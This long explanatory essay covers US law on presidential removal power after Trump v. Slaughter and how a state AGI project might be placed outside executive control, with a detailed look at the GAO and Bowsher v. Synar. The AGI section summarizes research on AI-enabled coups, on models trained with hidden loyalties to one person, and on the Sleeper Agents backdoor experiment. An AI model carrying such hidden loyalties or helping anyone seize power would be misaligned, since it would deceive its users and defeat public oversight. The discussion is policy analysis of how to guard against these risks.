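# Placing Public Bodies Outside Executive Control: Legislative, Quasi-Private, Contractor and Treaty Forms

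## How does a president control a public body, and what did the Supreme Court change in 2026?

The head of the executive does not control all public work. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for Congress, the Smithsonian Institution, a trust of mixed status, runs museums, member banks own the regional Federal Reserve banks, and universities and companies run government laboratories under contract. Parliamentary democracies have auditors who answer to parliament rather than to ministers, and states have founded international organizations by treaty. These forms differ in who appoints a body's leaders, who can dismiss them, who gives them orders and who pays for the work.

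For most of the past century, American legislators who wanted to keep a body at some distance from the president used a simpler device. They set up a commission whose members the president chose with the Senate's consent but could dismiss only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. This limit is called for-cause protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held it unconstitutional for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of competition and consumer law. The reasoning also applies to other agencies whose heads exercise executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law. Anyone designing a body that no single official should command now has to look to legislative, quasi-private, contractor or treaty forms. That would include the designers of a state-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most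 intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

### The levers

Dismissal is only one of the levers by which an official can steer a public body.

- Appointment settles who runs it. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Donald Trump named a new chair of the FTC from among its sitting members, as the statute allows.
- Dismissal settles who stays. That March, Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.
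- Orders tell the people in post what to do, or make them ask first. For decades a White House office has reviewed the costlier draft rules of ordinary agencies. An executive order of 2025 extended that review to many independent ones.
- Money works more slowly. The White House budget office can use the yearly budget process to influence an agency's policies.
- Contract terms matter where the government hires an outsider. A department that pays a university to run a laboratory can change the work it orders, or pick another operator when the contract runs out.
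- Access to information can stop work without a single dismissal. An auditor who cannot see a department's files has little to report, and a scientist without a security clearance cannot work on secret projects.
- Abolition normally takes an act of Congress, but a president can come close to it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), notes that some commissions, the National Transportation Safety Board among them, cannot act without a minimum number of members. A president who fires enough members and nominates no successors could leave such a board unable to act.

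Some of these powers extend to staff well below an agency's leadership. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual civil-service protection against dismissal. Congress has powers of its own, since it approves funding and can abolish the bodies it created, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee.

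### Who counts as an officer

The Constitution's Appointments Clause expressly regulates appointment. The president nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may instead let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. These rules do not apply to a body whose leaders are not officers, so the definition of "officer" matters to anyone looking for a form outside the president's control.

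*The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded from the Supreme Court's cases that an officer must hold a continuing position in the federal government and exercise significant authority under federal law. An earlier opinion by the office, *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), described that authority as a delegated portion of the government's sovereign power.

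"Continuing" has no exact boundary. In the nineteenth century the Court held that surgeons whom the government hired for occasional medical examinations were not officers. In 2018 it held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers because they had career appointments with duties and pay set by statute. Congress cannot avoid the clause by letting a post lapse and renewing it every year. An Attorney General whose post was renewed that way would still be an officer.

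Whether a body is part of the federal government does not depend on what Congress calls it. Congress stated in the law creating Amtrak that the passenger railway was not a government agency. In a 1995 free speech case, the Supreme Court still treated Amtrak as part of the government, because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government kept a permanent right to appoint most of its directors. The Office of Legal Counsel asks the same two questions, who created the body and who controls it, when it applies the Appointments Clause. A body that falls outside the test does not need officers appointed under that clause, but it is subject to the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets a private body hold responsibilities in a federal scheme only if it is subordinate to a federal agency.

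The significant authority test comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In that case, the Court rejected an election commission after Congress had appointed some of its members, according to Justia's *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices*.

Principal officers, such as department heads, answer directly to the president, while inferior officers have a superior who supervises them. In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* to the Preventive Services Task Force, a volunteer panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which services health insurers must cover. A federal appeals court had reasoned that members who must be "independent" and free from political pressure could not be inferior officers. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, as the Congressional Research Service reported in *Supreme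 Court’s Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025). It held that the members are inferior officers because the health secretary can dismiss them at will and keep their recommendations from taking effect. The word "independent" in the statute did not limit either power.

### From Myers to Seila Law

The Constitution's only provision for dismissing officials is impeachment by Congress, so the rest of the law on dismissal has developed through practice and court rulings.

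*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose after President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that the executive power includes the power to remove the people who carry out the laws. He relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the First Congress. The House had removed from a bill a clause making the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President", since the clause might suggest that the power was Congress's to give. Members substituted wording that assumed the president already had the power. Lawyers call this the Decision of 1789.

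Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously reached the opposite result. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. Justice George Sutherland held that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because the agency reported to Congress, advised courts and filled in the details of a general standard. He concluded that commissioners exercised no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect them from being fired at will. Within weeks, the House responded by adding the same protection to the bill for a new National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of commissions followed.

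*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) reached a similar result by different reasoning. By seven votes to one, the Court upheld limits on dismissing an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by high officials. The Court now asked whether such a limit interfered with the president's constitutional duties. But the justices also remarked that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would by 1988 count as executive "at least to some degree", which, if true, removed the original justification for protecting its commissioners from dismissal.

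The Supreme Court stopped extending *Humphrey's* to new cases after 2010, when it struck down a double layer of protection from dismissal at an accounting regulator in *Free Enterprise Fund*. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the bureau's single director at will. It made at-will dismissal the general rule, with exceptions for expert commissions that do not wield substantial executive power and for inferior officers with limited duties. In 2025 it let the president's dismissal of a labor board member take effect while the case continued, reasoning that the board probably exercised considerable executive power.

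### Trump v. Slaughter

Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's*. The appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. The justices divided six to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of it except Part III–B, a short section near the end on questions left for later. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson.

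Roberts argued from the structure of the office that the president must be free to dismiss subordinates. The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, who must take care that the laws be faithfully executed. No one can do that alone, so the president has assistants. In his view, the power they use is still the president's, and if they could use it against the president's wishes, the president would no longer hold all of the executive power.

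Roberts argued that one person should hold executive power because that makes it accountable, a reason he took from Alexander Hamilton's essays in support of the new Constitution. When several people share that power, each can blame the others, and voters cannot tell whom to punish. Roberts added that officials protected from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to come under Congress's influence. For this he cited a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters.

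The FTC writes rules with the force of law, for example on what counts as an unfair or deceptive practice. It investigates businesses and enforces its statutes and rules in its own hearings, where it can issue final orders. It also sues in federal court on behalf of the United States, and a recent case against Amazon led to a $2.5 billion judgment. Roberts held that all of this is executive power, and he overruled what was left of *Humphrey's*.

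The Court comes closest to a general test when it explains why that precedent had to be overruled: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". The Congressional Research Service highlights the same sentence in its advice to Congress. The sentence identifies one activity that is certainly executive, but it doesn't imply that work not directed at private parties is non-executive. Myers ran a post office and regulated nobody, yet Slaughter herself accepted that a postmaster's functions are purely executive. A body that only operates something for the government may therefore still be subject to presidential control.

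Sotomayor replied that Parliament often limited the English Crown's power to remove officials, so a president who could remove them without limit would have more power over them than the king against whom the colonies rebelled. The Constitutional Convention did not discuss removal, and Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". In Sotomayor's account, the Decision of 1789 settled only that the president could remove officials without the Senate's consent, and no version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit the reasons for removal. The First Congress also put the Chief Justice and the Vice President, neither of whom the president could fire, on a five-member commission that managed the national debt. From 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways, Congresses and presidents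 of both parties routinely set up commissions whose members were protected from removal.

Roberts replied to several of these points, though not to the one about the English Crown. He argued that Hamilton may have meant "replace" when he wrote "displace", and that by 1793 Hamilton had placed removal within the president's executive power. The other three members of the debt commission, he added, were cabinet secretaries whom the president could fire at any time, and the president could have removed the remaining two from the commission while leaving them in their main offices. Sotomayor found no evidence that any president ever did so. On long practice, Roberts noted that in 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, a device for overriding executive decisions, even though Congress had written it into law nearly 300 times.

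Roberts and Sotomayor disagreed over what kind of power removal is. Roberts treated it as part of the executive power, like the power to pardon, so Congress can neither limit nor abolish it. Sotomayor treated it as a default that applies until Congress legislates otherwise. The events of 1789 fit either view. Both sides cited Saikrishna Prakash, who has written that the early statutes implied a constitutional power of removal, and also that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the authority to modify it. The majority's case therefore rests more on constitutional structure than on the record of the 1789 debate.

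Sotomayor also objected that the new rule's limits are unclear. Roberts left open whether Tax Court judges may keep their protection, though he had just held that hearings inside the FTC are executive. He quoted James Madison on a chain of dependence reaching "the lowest officers", but did not address whether civil servants can keep their job security. He treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as different because of its history, but did not explain how closely another agency would have to resemble it to be treated the same way.

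The majority responded mostly by attacking the alternatives. Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's* had no usable boundary either, and he listed five competing readings of it from recent opinions and briefs. He also argued that Slaughter's proposed test, which asks only whether a limit on dismissal is reasonable, would let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. He did not draw his own boundary, saying only that the FTC lay so far inside it that he had no need to. That is a normal way to decide a case, but it leaves Sotomayor's questions unanswered.

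The law firm Jones Day, in *SCOTUS* (2026), expects the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling to invite arguments that the president's removal power also covers inferior officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

### What the ruling leaves open

Congress can still respond inside the executive branch by taking powers back from the commissions, splitting them up or abolishing them. It could also require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, so that the president's party could not act alone. The Congressional Research Service lists these options and warns that the procedural ones may make an agency slow or unable to act. Gorsuch argued that taking powers back would be harder than granting them was. Congress granted them by simple majority, but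 a president who enjoys controlling them will veto any bill to remove them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A quorum rule can block an agency from acting, but it does not give anyone other than the president the power to direct it.

A body can escape that power only through one of the openings Roberts left, which are narrower than they may look.

The Court was firmest about bodies that help Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions, so long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President". Thomas joined this passage, so it has six votes. Such bodies may have only modest powers. The opinion contrasts the power to sue, which belongs to the executive, with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which can count as help to the legislature.

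Just before that, Roberts discusses a "branchless" agency. In his account, *Humphrey's* survives only in the observation that an agency with no part of the executive power need not fall under the president's power of removal. In support he cited a dissent by Justice Antonin Scalia, who saw no strict constitutional obstacle to a branchless agency that exercises "no governmental power". The two descriptions differ because a body might hold some governmental power that is not executive, and it would then fit Roberts's description but not Scalia's.

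Scalia's lone dissent in a 1989 case, about the commission that drafts sentencing guidelines for federal judges, gives little support to a body outside the three branches. As William K. Kelley explains in an article on Scalia and delegation, he thought the commission unconstitutional because Congress had given it nothing to do except make rules. On Scalia's reasoning, a body outside the branches could study and advise, but it could not bind anyone. Even that is more than the administration's supporters tend to allow. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR in an interview carried in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that everything must be in one of the three branches.

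The remaining openings are in Part III–B, which Thomas did not join, though he did not explain why. It has five votes, and the dissenters, who would let Congress do much more, are unlikely to object to it. Roberts wrote there that not every office Congress creates carries executive "or even sovereign" power. His examples are the Boy Scouts of America, a society of florists, and Georgetown University, all of which have charters from Congress. They show that a federal charter does not by itself bring a body under presidential control, but none of these organizations does the government's work. The opinion does not settle how much public work a chartered body could take on before it lost the exemption.

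Roberts also left open the possibility that some functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch" are exempt from the rule. His one example is the Federal Reserve, as successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the for-cause protection of the Federal Reserve's governors on that ground. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), reads the sentence as also covering agencies of the legislative branch. That reading is plausible, but Roberts named no such agencies there, and the earlier passage on assistance to Congress supports them better. The argument from tradition is weak for a new kind of work, since it depends on a predecessor from the early republic.

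Some of the alternative forms fit these openings better than others. An agency under Congress can rely on the passage about assistance if it keeps to inquiry and advice. A quasi-private body has private owners or members but does a public task under statute. It needs either a history like the Federal Reserve's or a convincing argument that it holds no governmental power of its own. Contractors and treaty organizations rely instead on the definition of an officer. If their managers hold no position in the federal government, the president has no constitutional power to dismiss them, though a private contractor must still work under a federal agency's supervision.

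For-cause protection is not the main safeguard in any of these cases. Congress can still write it into a statute, but the clause is now likely to be void if the body's heads exercise executive power. Where the clause is valid, it is because the body already fits one of the openings. Even a valid clause protects only against dismissal, so the body could still lose its budget, its contract or its access to secret files.

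## What would an AGI project do, and which of its tasks are executive?

Some researchers want an AGI project beyond any one official's reach because they think advanced AI could let a small group take over a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought. They observe that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the ministries and a large workforce to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, an attempt to take power fails. AI that can do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

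An official could then staff an army or a ministry with systems trained to obey only that official. Davidson and colleagues also fear hidden loyalties. Someone with access to training could build a model that works normally for its users but serves one person when the chance comes. If that model later helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Their other concern is exclusive access. A project well ahead of its rivals might be the only one with access to the best AI help with cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy, and its leaders could act before anyone else had a defense.

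Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument is a forecast. The evidence on hidden loyalties is partial. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a conditional behavior planted by a developer can survive such training, although a trigger like this is much cruder than loyalty to a person.

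Davidson and colleagues want to spread control through outside audits for hidden loyalties, AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, and access to the strongest systems for several institutions at once. Independence from the president would not spread control by itself, because a project director whom nobody could dismiss would also have sole control.

### The case for presidential control

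Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a different view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development, and he preferred its chain of command, checked by courts and elections, to control by a company's chief executive. He was arguing against private control, not an independent public body, but much of his reasoning applies to both. A project that could decide a war is close to being part of the armed forces, and the Constitution makes the president their commander in chief. An appointed board with the same power would not be accountable to voters.

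The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* gave more general reasons that an opponent of an independent project could borrow. Roberts quoted Hamilton's view that an executive of several people loses "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", qualities that matter greatly in defense. He also recalled that Edmund Randolph feared at the Constitutional Convention that a single executive would be "the foetus of monarchy", and that James Wilson answered that it was the best safeguard against monarchy.

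Wilson's answer assumes that voters and Congress can still remove a president who abuses the office. Davidson and colleagues worry about a president who no longer needs the people who would enforce that removal. But their argument gives no reason to let a board overrule the president on how to respond to an attack. Quick command is needed when AI is used, whereas hidden loyalties enter during training, and an auditor might catch them before anyone uses the system. A designer can therefore accept presidential command over some of a project's work and still look for another institution to handle the rest.

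### Five tasks

The table divides the work into five tasks and gives the likely legal position of each after *Slaughter*.

| Task | What it involves | Is it executive power? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Building models and settling whom they obey | Lawyers could differ |
| Custody | Guarding the models and the computers that run them | Lawyers could differ; much depends on whether the custodian may refuse the president |
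| Testing and auditing | Looking for dangers and hidden loyalties, and reporting them | Probably not, if the testers only inquire and report |
| Licensing or blocking | Deciding which other developers may train or release a model | Clearly yes |
| Use by the state | Running the models in the armed forces and civil agencies | Clearly yes, except for use by Congress and the courts |

Combining the tasks in one body can bring all of them under the president's control. The FTC studied industries and reported to Congress as well as suing companies, but its commissioners still lost their protection from dismissal. A project that both audited models and licensed developers would probably come under the president's control too, even if a separate audit office could have stayed outside it.

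### Licensing other developers

A licensing body would have to define unacceptable risk, rule on each developer's case, and take those who ignored it to court. The majority in *Slaughter* treated all these powers as executive. Roberts described the power to fill out a vague statute through discretionary choices, largely beyond the reach of courts, as "executive through and through".

Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a broad power of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for a federal law. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block a model's release, and also its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary and secret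 decisions. Such a process could produce a record and reasons for a court to check, but it would not change who decides, since the president could dismiss the head of the agency and choose someone with other views.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is narrower. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would ask a judge to order the block (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026).

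The power remains executive even when a judge is involved. Roberts placed the discretion to seek a court order at the core of executive authority. A judge could stop a president from blocking a rival developer on a pretext, which would matter if the state had its own project and wanted exclusive access to the strongest AI. But a judge cannot act until someone brings a case, so a president who wanted a dangerous model released could tell the department not to file one.

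High thresholds similarly limit both abuse by the government and its ability to stop a dangerous release. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop such a release than it already is, and called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic agreed to revise its draft after the criticism, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

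Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would rely on lawsuits for civil penalties. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *US Federal* that the US Attorney General could bring these suits, and in some circumstances state attorneys general could too. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, so this would put some enforcement beyond presidential control. The legal footing for that arrangement is uncertain. One of the Supreme Court's objections to a gun law in *Printz v. United States* (1997) was that Congress had given federal work to local police chiefs without meaningful presidential control. But that law forced the chiefs to take part, whereas a state attorney general could choose whether to sue.

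The same proposal would override many state laws on AI. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that the override made it harmful on balance as written. State officials enforce those laws, so the override would also remove enforcers who do not answer to the president.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of all these designs, a department gives the president the most direct control, because its head would be a principal officer whom the president nominates and can dismiss at will. Such a department could enforce a ban effectively against companies, but it would have little power to resist a president who wanted to exempt a government project.

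None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes.

### Use by the state

Military use of AGI is the clearest case of an executive task, because the Constitution itself gives the president command of the armed forces. Civil agencies that used AGI to collect taxes, decide on benefits or investigate crimes would be carrying out the law, which is executive work in the ordinary sense.

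Congress can still set limits. The Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces, and an 1878 statute restricts the army's role in enforcing domestic law. Congress could, for example, forbid the use of AGI against political opponents or require a human signature before an attack, but it could not give command to another official. Such limits also depend on people or systems that will refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could remove those people.

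Congress and the courts could also use the project's models, and that use would not be executive. A congressional committee might run a model to examine the defense budget or to check another model for signs of a hidden loyalty. Giving the other branches their own access would follow the advice to share capability among several institutions, while leaving the president's command intact.

### Testing and auditing

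The case for placing a task outside the executive is strongest for testing. An office that tested the state's own models and reported to Congress would fit the opening that Roberts left for investigative work in aid of Congress. It would give no orders to private companies, and Congress could use its findings to write laws or decide on funding.

Testing private developers is harder to classify. Roberts discussed the FTC's investigations of companies together with its enforcement power. An inquiry that prepares a prosecution is executive, but a similar inquiry that informs Congress may be legislative. The effect of the results also matters. If a statute barred the release of any model that failed a test, the testers would in practice decide whether a company could sell its product, and a court would probably treat them as licensors.

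Amodei would have government agencies, outside organizations they license, or both test frontier models. He would also require companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. Private testers need not be officers of the United States. But the agency that licenses them can also revoke their licenses, so the president would keep indirect control over who does the testing.

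Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. They would decide nothing themselves, which should satisfy the rule that private bodies in a federal scheme must be subordinate to an agency. According to Bot Mutiny, the developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition prevents the crudest form of pressure, but a developer choosing its next evaluator could still prefer one with a record of mild reports.

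A voluntary arrangement avoids the question of executive power because auditors who work by agreement are not carrying out a statute. However, they also have no legal right to stay if a company changes its mind. One example is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

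### Custody

The main thing to guard is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough specialized chips can run the model or retrain it to obey someone else. A custodian might hold the only complete copy, or one of several digital keys that people must combine before running or altering the model.

Guarding a file of model weights does not regulate anyone, so the Court's sentence about action "against private parties" does not cover it. Whether the work is executive probably depends on how much discretion the custodian has. If Congress fixed the conditions in advance, for instance by requiring the custodian to release the weights when two named officials ask in writing, the custodian would have little discretion, and a lawyer could fairly call the work clerical. A custodian who could refuse the president during a crisis would be making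 a military judgment, and a court would probably see that as either executive power or interference with the commander in chief.

Congress faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of them from the army to a civilian commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. The act also let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The commission could therefore withhold weapons from a general acting alone, but it had no right to withhold them from the president.

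Secrecy gives the executive branch another means of control. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the president's authority over access to national security secrets to the Constitution. If the weights were classified, a custodian outside the executive branch might still need staff with clearances that the executive branch grants and can withdraw.

### Research and training

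A laboratory that trains a model gives no orders to private parties, and universities, including chartered ones such as Georgetown, do similar work. A scientist who designs experiments also seems to lack the significant authority that makes someone an officer.

The president's lawyers would have good replies. The project would spend public money to carry out a statute and might produce a weapon, and the postmaster in *Myers* regulated nobody either. They could add that research includes deciding whose instructions a model follows and which orders it refuses, a decision of great political weight. If every department later ran the same model, that decision would shape how all of them carried out the law.

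Congress could settle part of the decision in the statute, so that neither the researchers nor the president would make it. The law might require that every model refuse to help anyone hold office unlawfully, and that no individual be able to change this alone. Researchers would then build to a specification, as a shipyard does. Someone would still have to interpret the specification, and the dispute over executive power would then be about that person.

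Proposals for a national project have paid less attention to this question than to speed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give the AI industry's needs the highest priority in government procurement. The Genesis Mission, a federal program of AI for science, is also in the executive branch, under the Department of Energy. Under the commission's plan, contractors would do much of the research, and most of their scientists would not be federal officers. But federal officers would write the contracts, and unless Congress said otherwise, they could specify whom the models obey.

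## Can Congress run a body itself? The Government Accountability Office

An office that tested the government's own AI models and reported to Congress would have a working precedent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress founded in 1921 as the General Accounting Office, audits federal spending from within the legislative branch. The president cannot dismiss its head, the Comptroller General. In return, the office may not carry out the law. It can investigate a department and report to Congress, but it cannot make the department stop. The president does keep one power over the office, which is to nominate each new Comptroller General. In November 2026 President Trump nominated an official from the White House budget office, whose handling of federal money the GAO had repeatedly found illegal.

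### What the office does and who runs it

The GAO has about 3,000 employees, who audit accounts, evaluate programs, investigate suspected waste and give legal opinions on how agencies may spend their money. Congressional committees request much of this work and statutes require most of the rest, according to GAO's *U.S. Comptroller General*. *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, a guide by two advocacy groups, the National Taxpayers Union and POGO, credits the GAO with more than $1.2 trillion in financial benefits between 2001 and 2021. Such totals depend on estimates of what agencies would otherwise have spent.

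Congress funds the GAO through yearly appropriations. The president must pass on legislative agencies' budget requests unchanged, so the White House cannot cut the GAO's request as it can a department's. Congress itself can cut the GAO's budget, and in 2025 a House committee proposed reducing it by about half, though the final law kept it roughly level.

When the top post, Comptroller General, falls vacant, a 1980 law calls for a commission of ten members of Congress: the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the chairs and senior minority members of two oversight committees. The commission recommends at least three people to the president, who may ask for more names. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate votes. A Comptroller General is limited to one 15-year term.

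The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the commission to recommend candidates but does not expressly require the president to nominate one of them. The GAO says the president chooses from the recommended names, and Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama all did so. A law that limited the president to the commission's list might conflict with the Appointments Clause.

### Why removal is so difficult

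Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment, which takes a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. It can also remove one by joint resolution, which, like a bill, must pass both houses and then goes to the president. Before passing the resolution, Congress must give the Comptroller General notice and a chance for a hearing. The only permitted grounds for a resolution are permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude.

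If the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, which Justice Byron White pointed out in 1986 is a higher bar than impeachment. Congress gave the president a part in the process after President Wilson vetoed an earlier version of the law in 1920 because it let Congress remove the Comptroller General without the president. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General, and according to White, none of the six who had served by 1986 had even been threatened with removal.

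The veto protects a Comptroller General only if the president wants to keep them. If the president and both houses agreed that the Comptroller General was "inefficient", the remaining obstacles to removal would be a filibuster by the Senate minority and perhaps a lawsuit, and nobody knows how closely a court would examine the grounds. The veto would also keep a president's ally in the post after most of Congress had lost confidence in them.

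### What Congress may keep for itself

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) dealt with appointments to the Federal Election Commission, which Congress had created with six voting members. The president, the Speaker and the president pro tempore each chose two. The Supreme Court held that Congress could let people it had appointed gather information and hold inquiries, because it could give that work to one of its own committees. Only officers chosen as the Appointments Clause prescribes could write binding rules or sue people who broke election law. The Court was especially firm about lawsuits because the Constitution gives the president the duty to see that the laws are carried out. Roberts's phrase in *Slaughter* about powers of an "investigative and informative nature" comes from this part of *Buckley*.

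*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned whether one house of Congress could reverse a decision that Congress had delegated to an official. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Attorney General suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives reversed that decision on its own, under a statute that let either house do so. The Court held that Congress may change such a decision only by passing a law, which requires a vote of both houses and either the president's signature or a veto override. Once Congress has delegated a decision to an official, it has to accept the result or change the statute.

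### Bowsher v. Synar

Congress gave the GAO's head an unusually large power in December 1985, when Charles Bowsher held the post. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a ceiling on the federal deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the expected deficit exceeded the ceiling by more than a set margin, spending cuts would follow, half from defense and half from other programs, with some exemptions. The law laid down a procedure:

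1. The directors of the White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office estimated the deficit, worked out the cuts program by program, and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General.
2. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures, made an independent judgment and reported the necessary cuts to the president.
3. The president had to order exactly those cuts.
4. Congress had a short time to find other savings. If it found none, the order took effect.

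The House wanted the Comptroller General as an intermediary because it thought the president's budget office would favor the executive. Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the bill, sued within hours of its signing. A union of federal employees also sued, because the act had suspended a cost-of-living increase for its members. A special three-judge court that included Antonin Scalia ruled for them, and in July 1986 the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two.

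Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for five of the seven, in an opinion available on Justia. He started from the rule that Congress may remove an official who carries out the law only by impeachment. He reasoned that officials obey whoever can remove them, so a wider removal power would let Congress control how they applied its statutes. That would amount to the kind of veto the Court had rejected in *Chadha*.

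Burger then had to show that Congress controlled the Comptroller General. He argued that Congress could read words such as "inefficiency" broadly enough to punish almost any disagreement. He also cited statutes and statements by past Comptrollers General that placed the office in the legislative branch.

The Court still had to decide whether setting the cuts counted as carrying out the law. The law's defenders called the work mechanical. Burger replied that the Comptroller General had to interpret the statute and judge uncertain economic facts, and that the president then had to obey the result. He wrote that interpreting a law to put it into effect is "the very essence" of execution.

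The Court could have saved the new budget powers by striking down the old removal clause instead. Burger declined, partly because the change might have put the GAO's head under the president, and partly because the act included a fallback under which Congress would vote on the cuts itself.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, reached the same result for a different reason. He saw no evidence that Congress had ever threatened a Comptroller General over policy. He also did not find the label "executive" much help, because the label for a function could change depending on which office performed it. If Congress set the same cuts under the fallback, for example, everyone would call that legislation. Stevens objected that the Comptroller General worked for Congress. Congress can make policy that binds the nation only by passing a law, so it could not avoid that procedure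 by handing the decision to its own agent.

White's dissent gives the most convincing account of how the office works in practice. A joint resolution goes through both houses and to the president, so removal by that route met the requirements of *Chadha*. He thought the difficulty of removal made the Comptroller General one of the most independent officers in the government. Justice Harry Blackmun, who also dissented, would have struck down the unused removal clause rather than the budget law.

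White's solution relied on the fact that the majority had not required every official with executive power to be removable at will by the president. In *Slaughter* the Court has now imposed that requirement on the heads of agencies that exercise such power. Congress therefore cannot make the GAO an independent enforcer by giving up its own removal power. Under Stevens's reasoning, this would have failed in 1986 too, because the office would still have served Congress.

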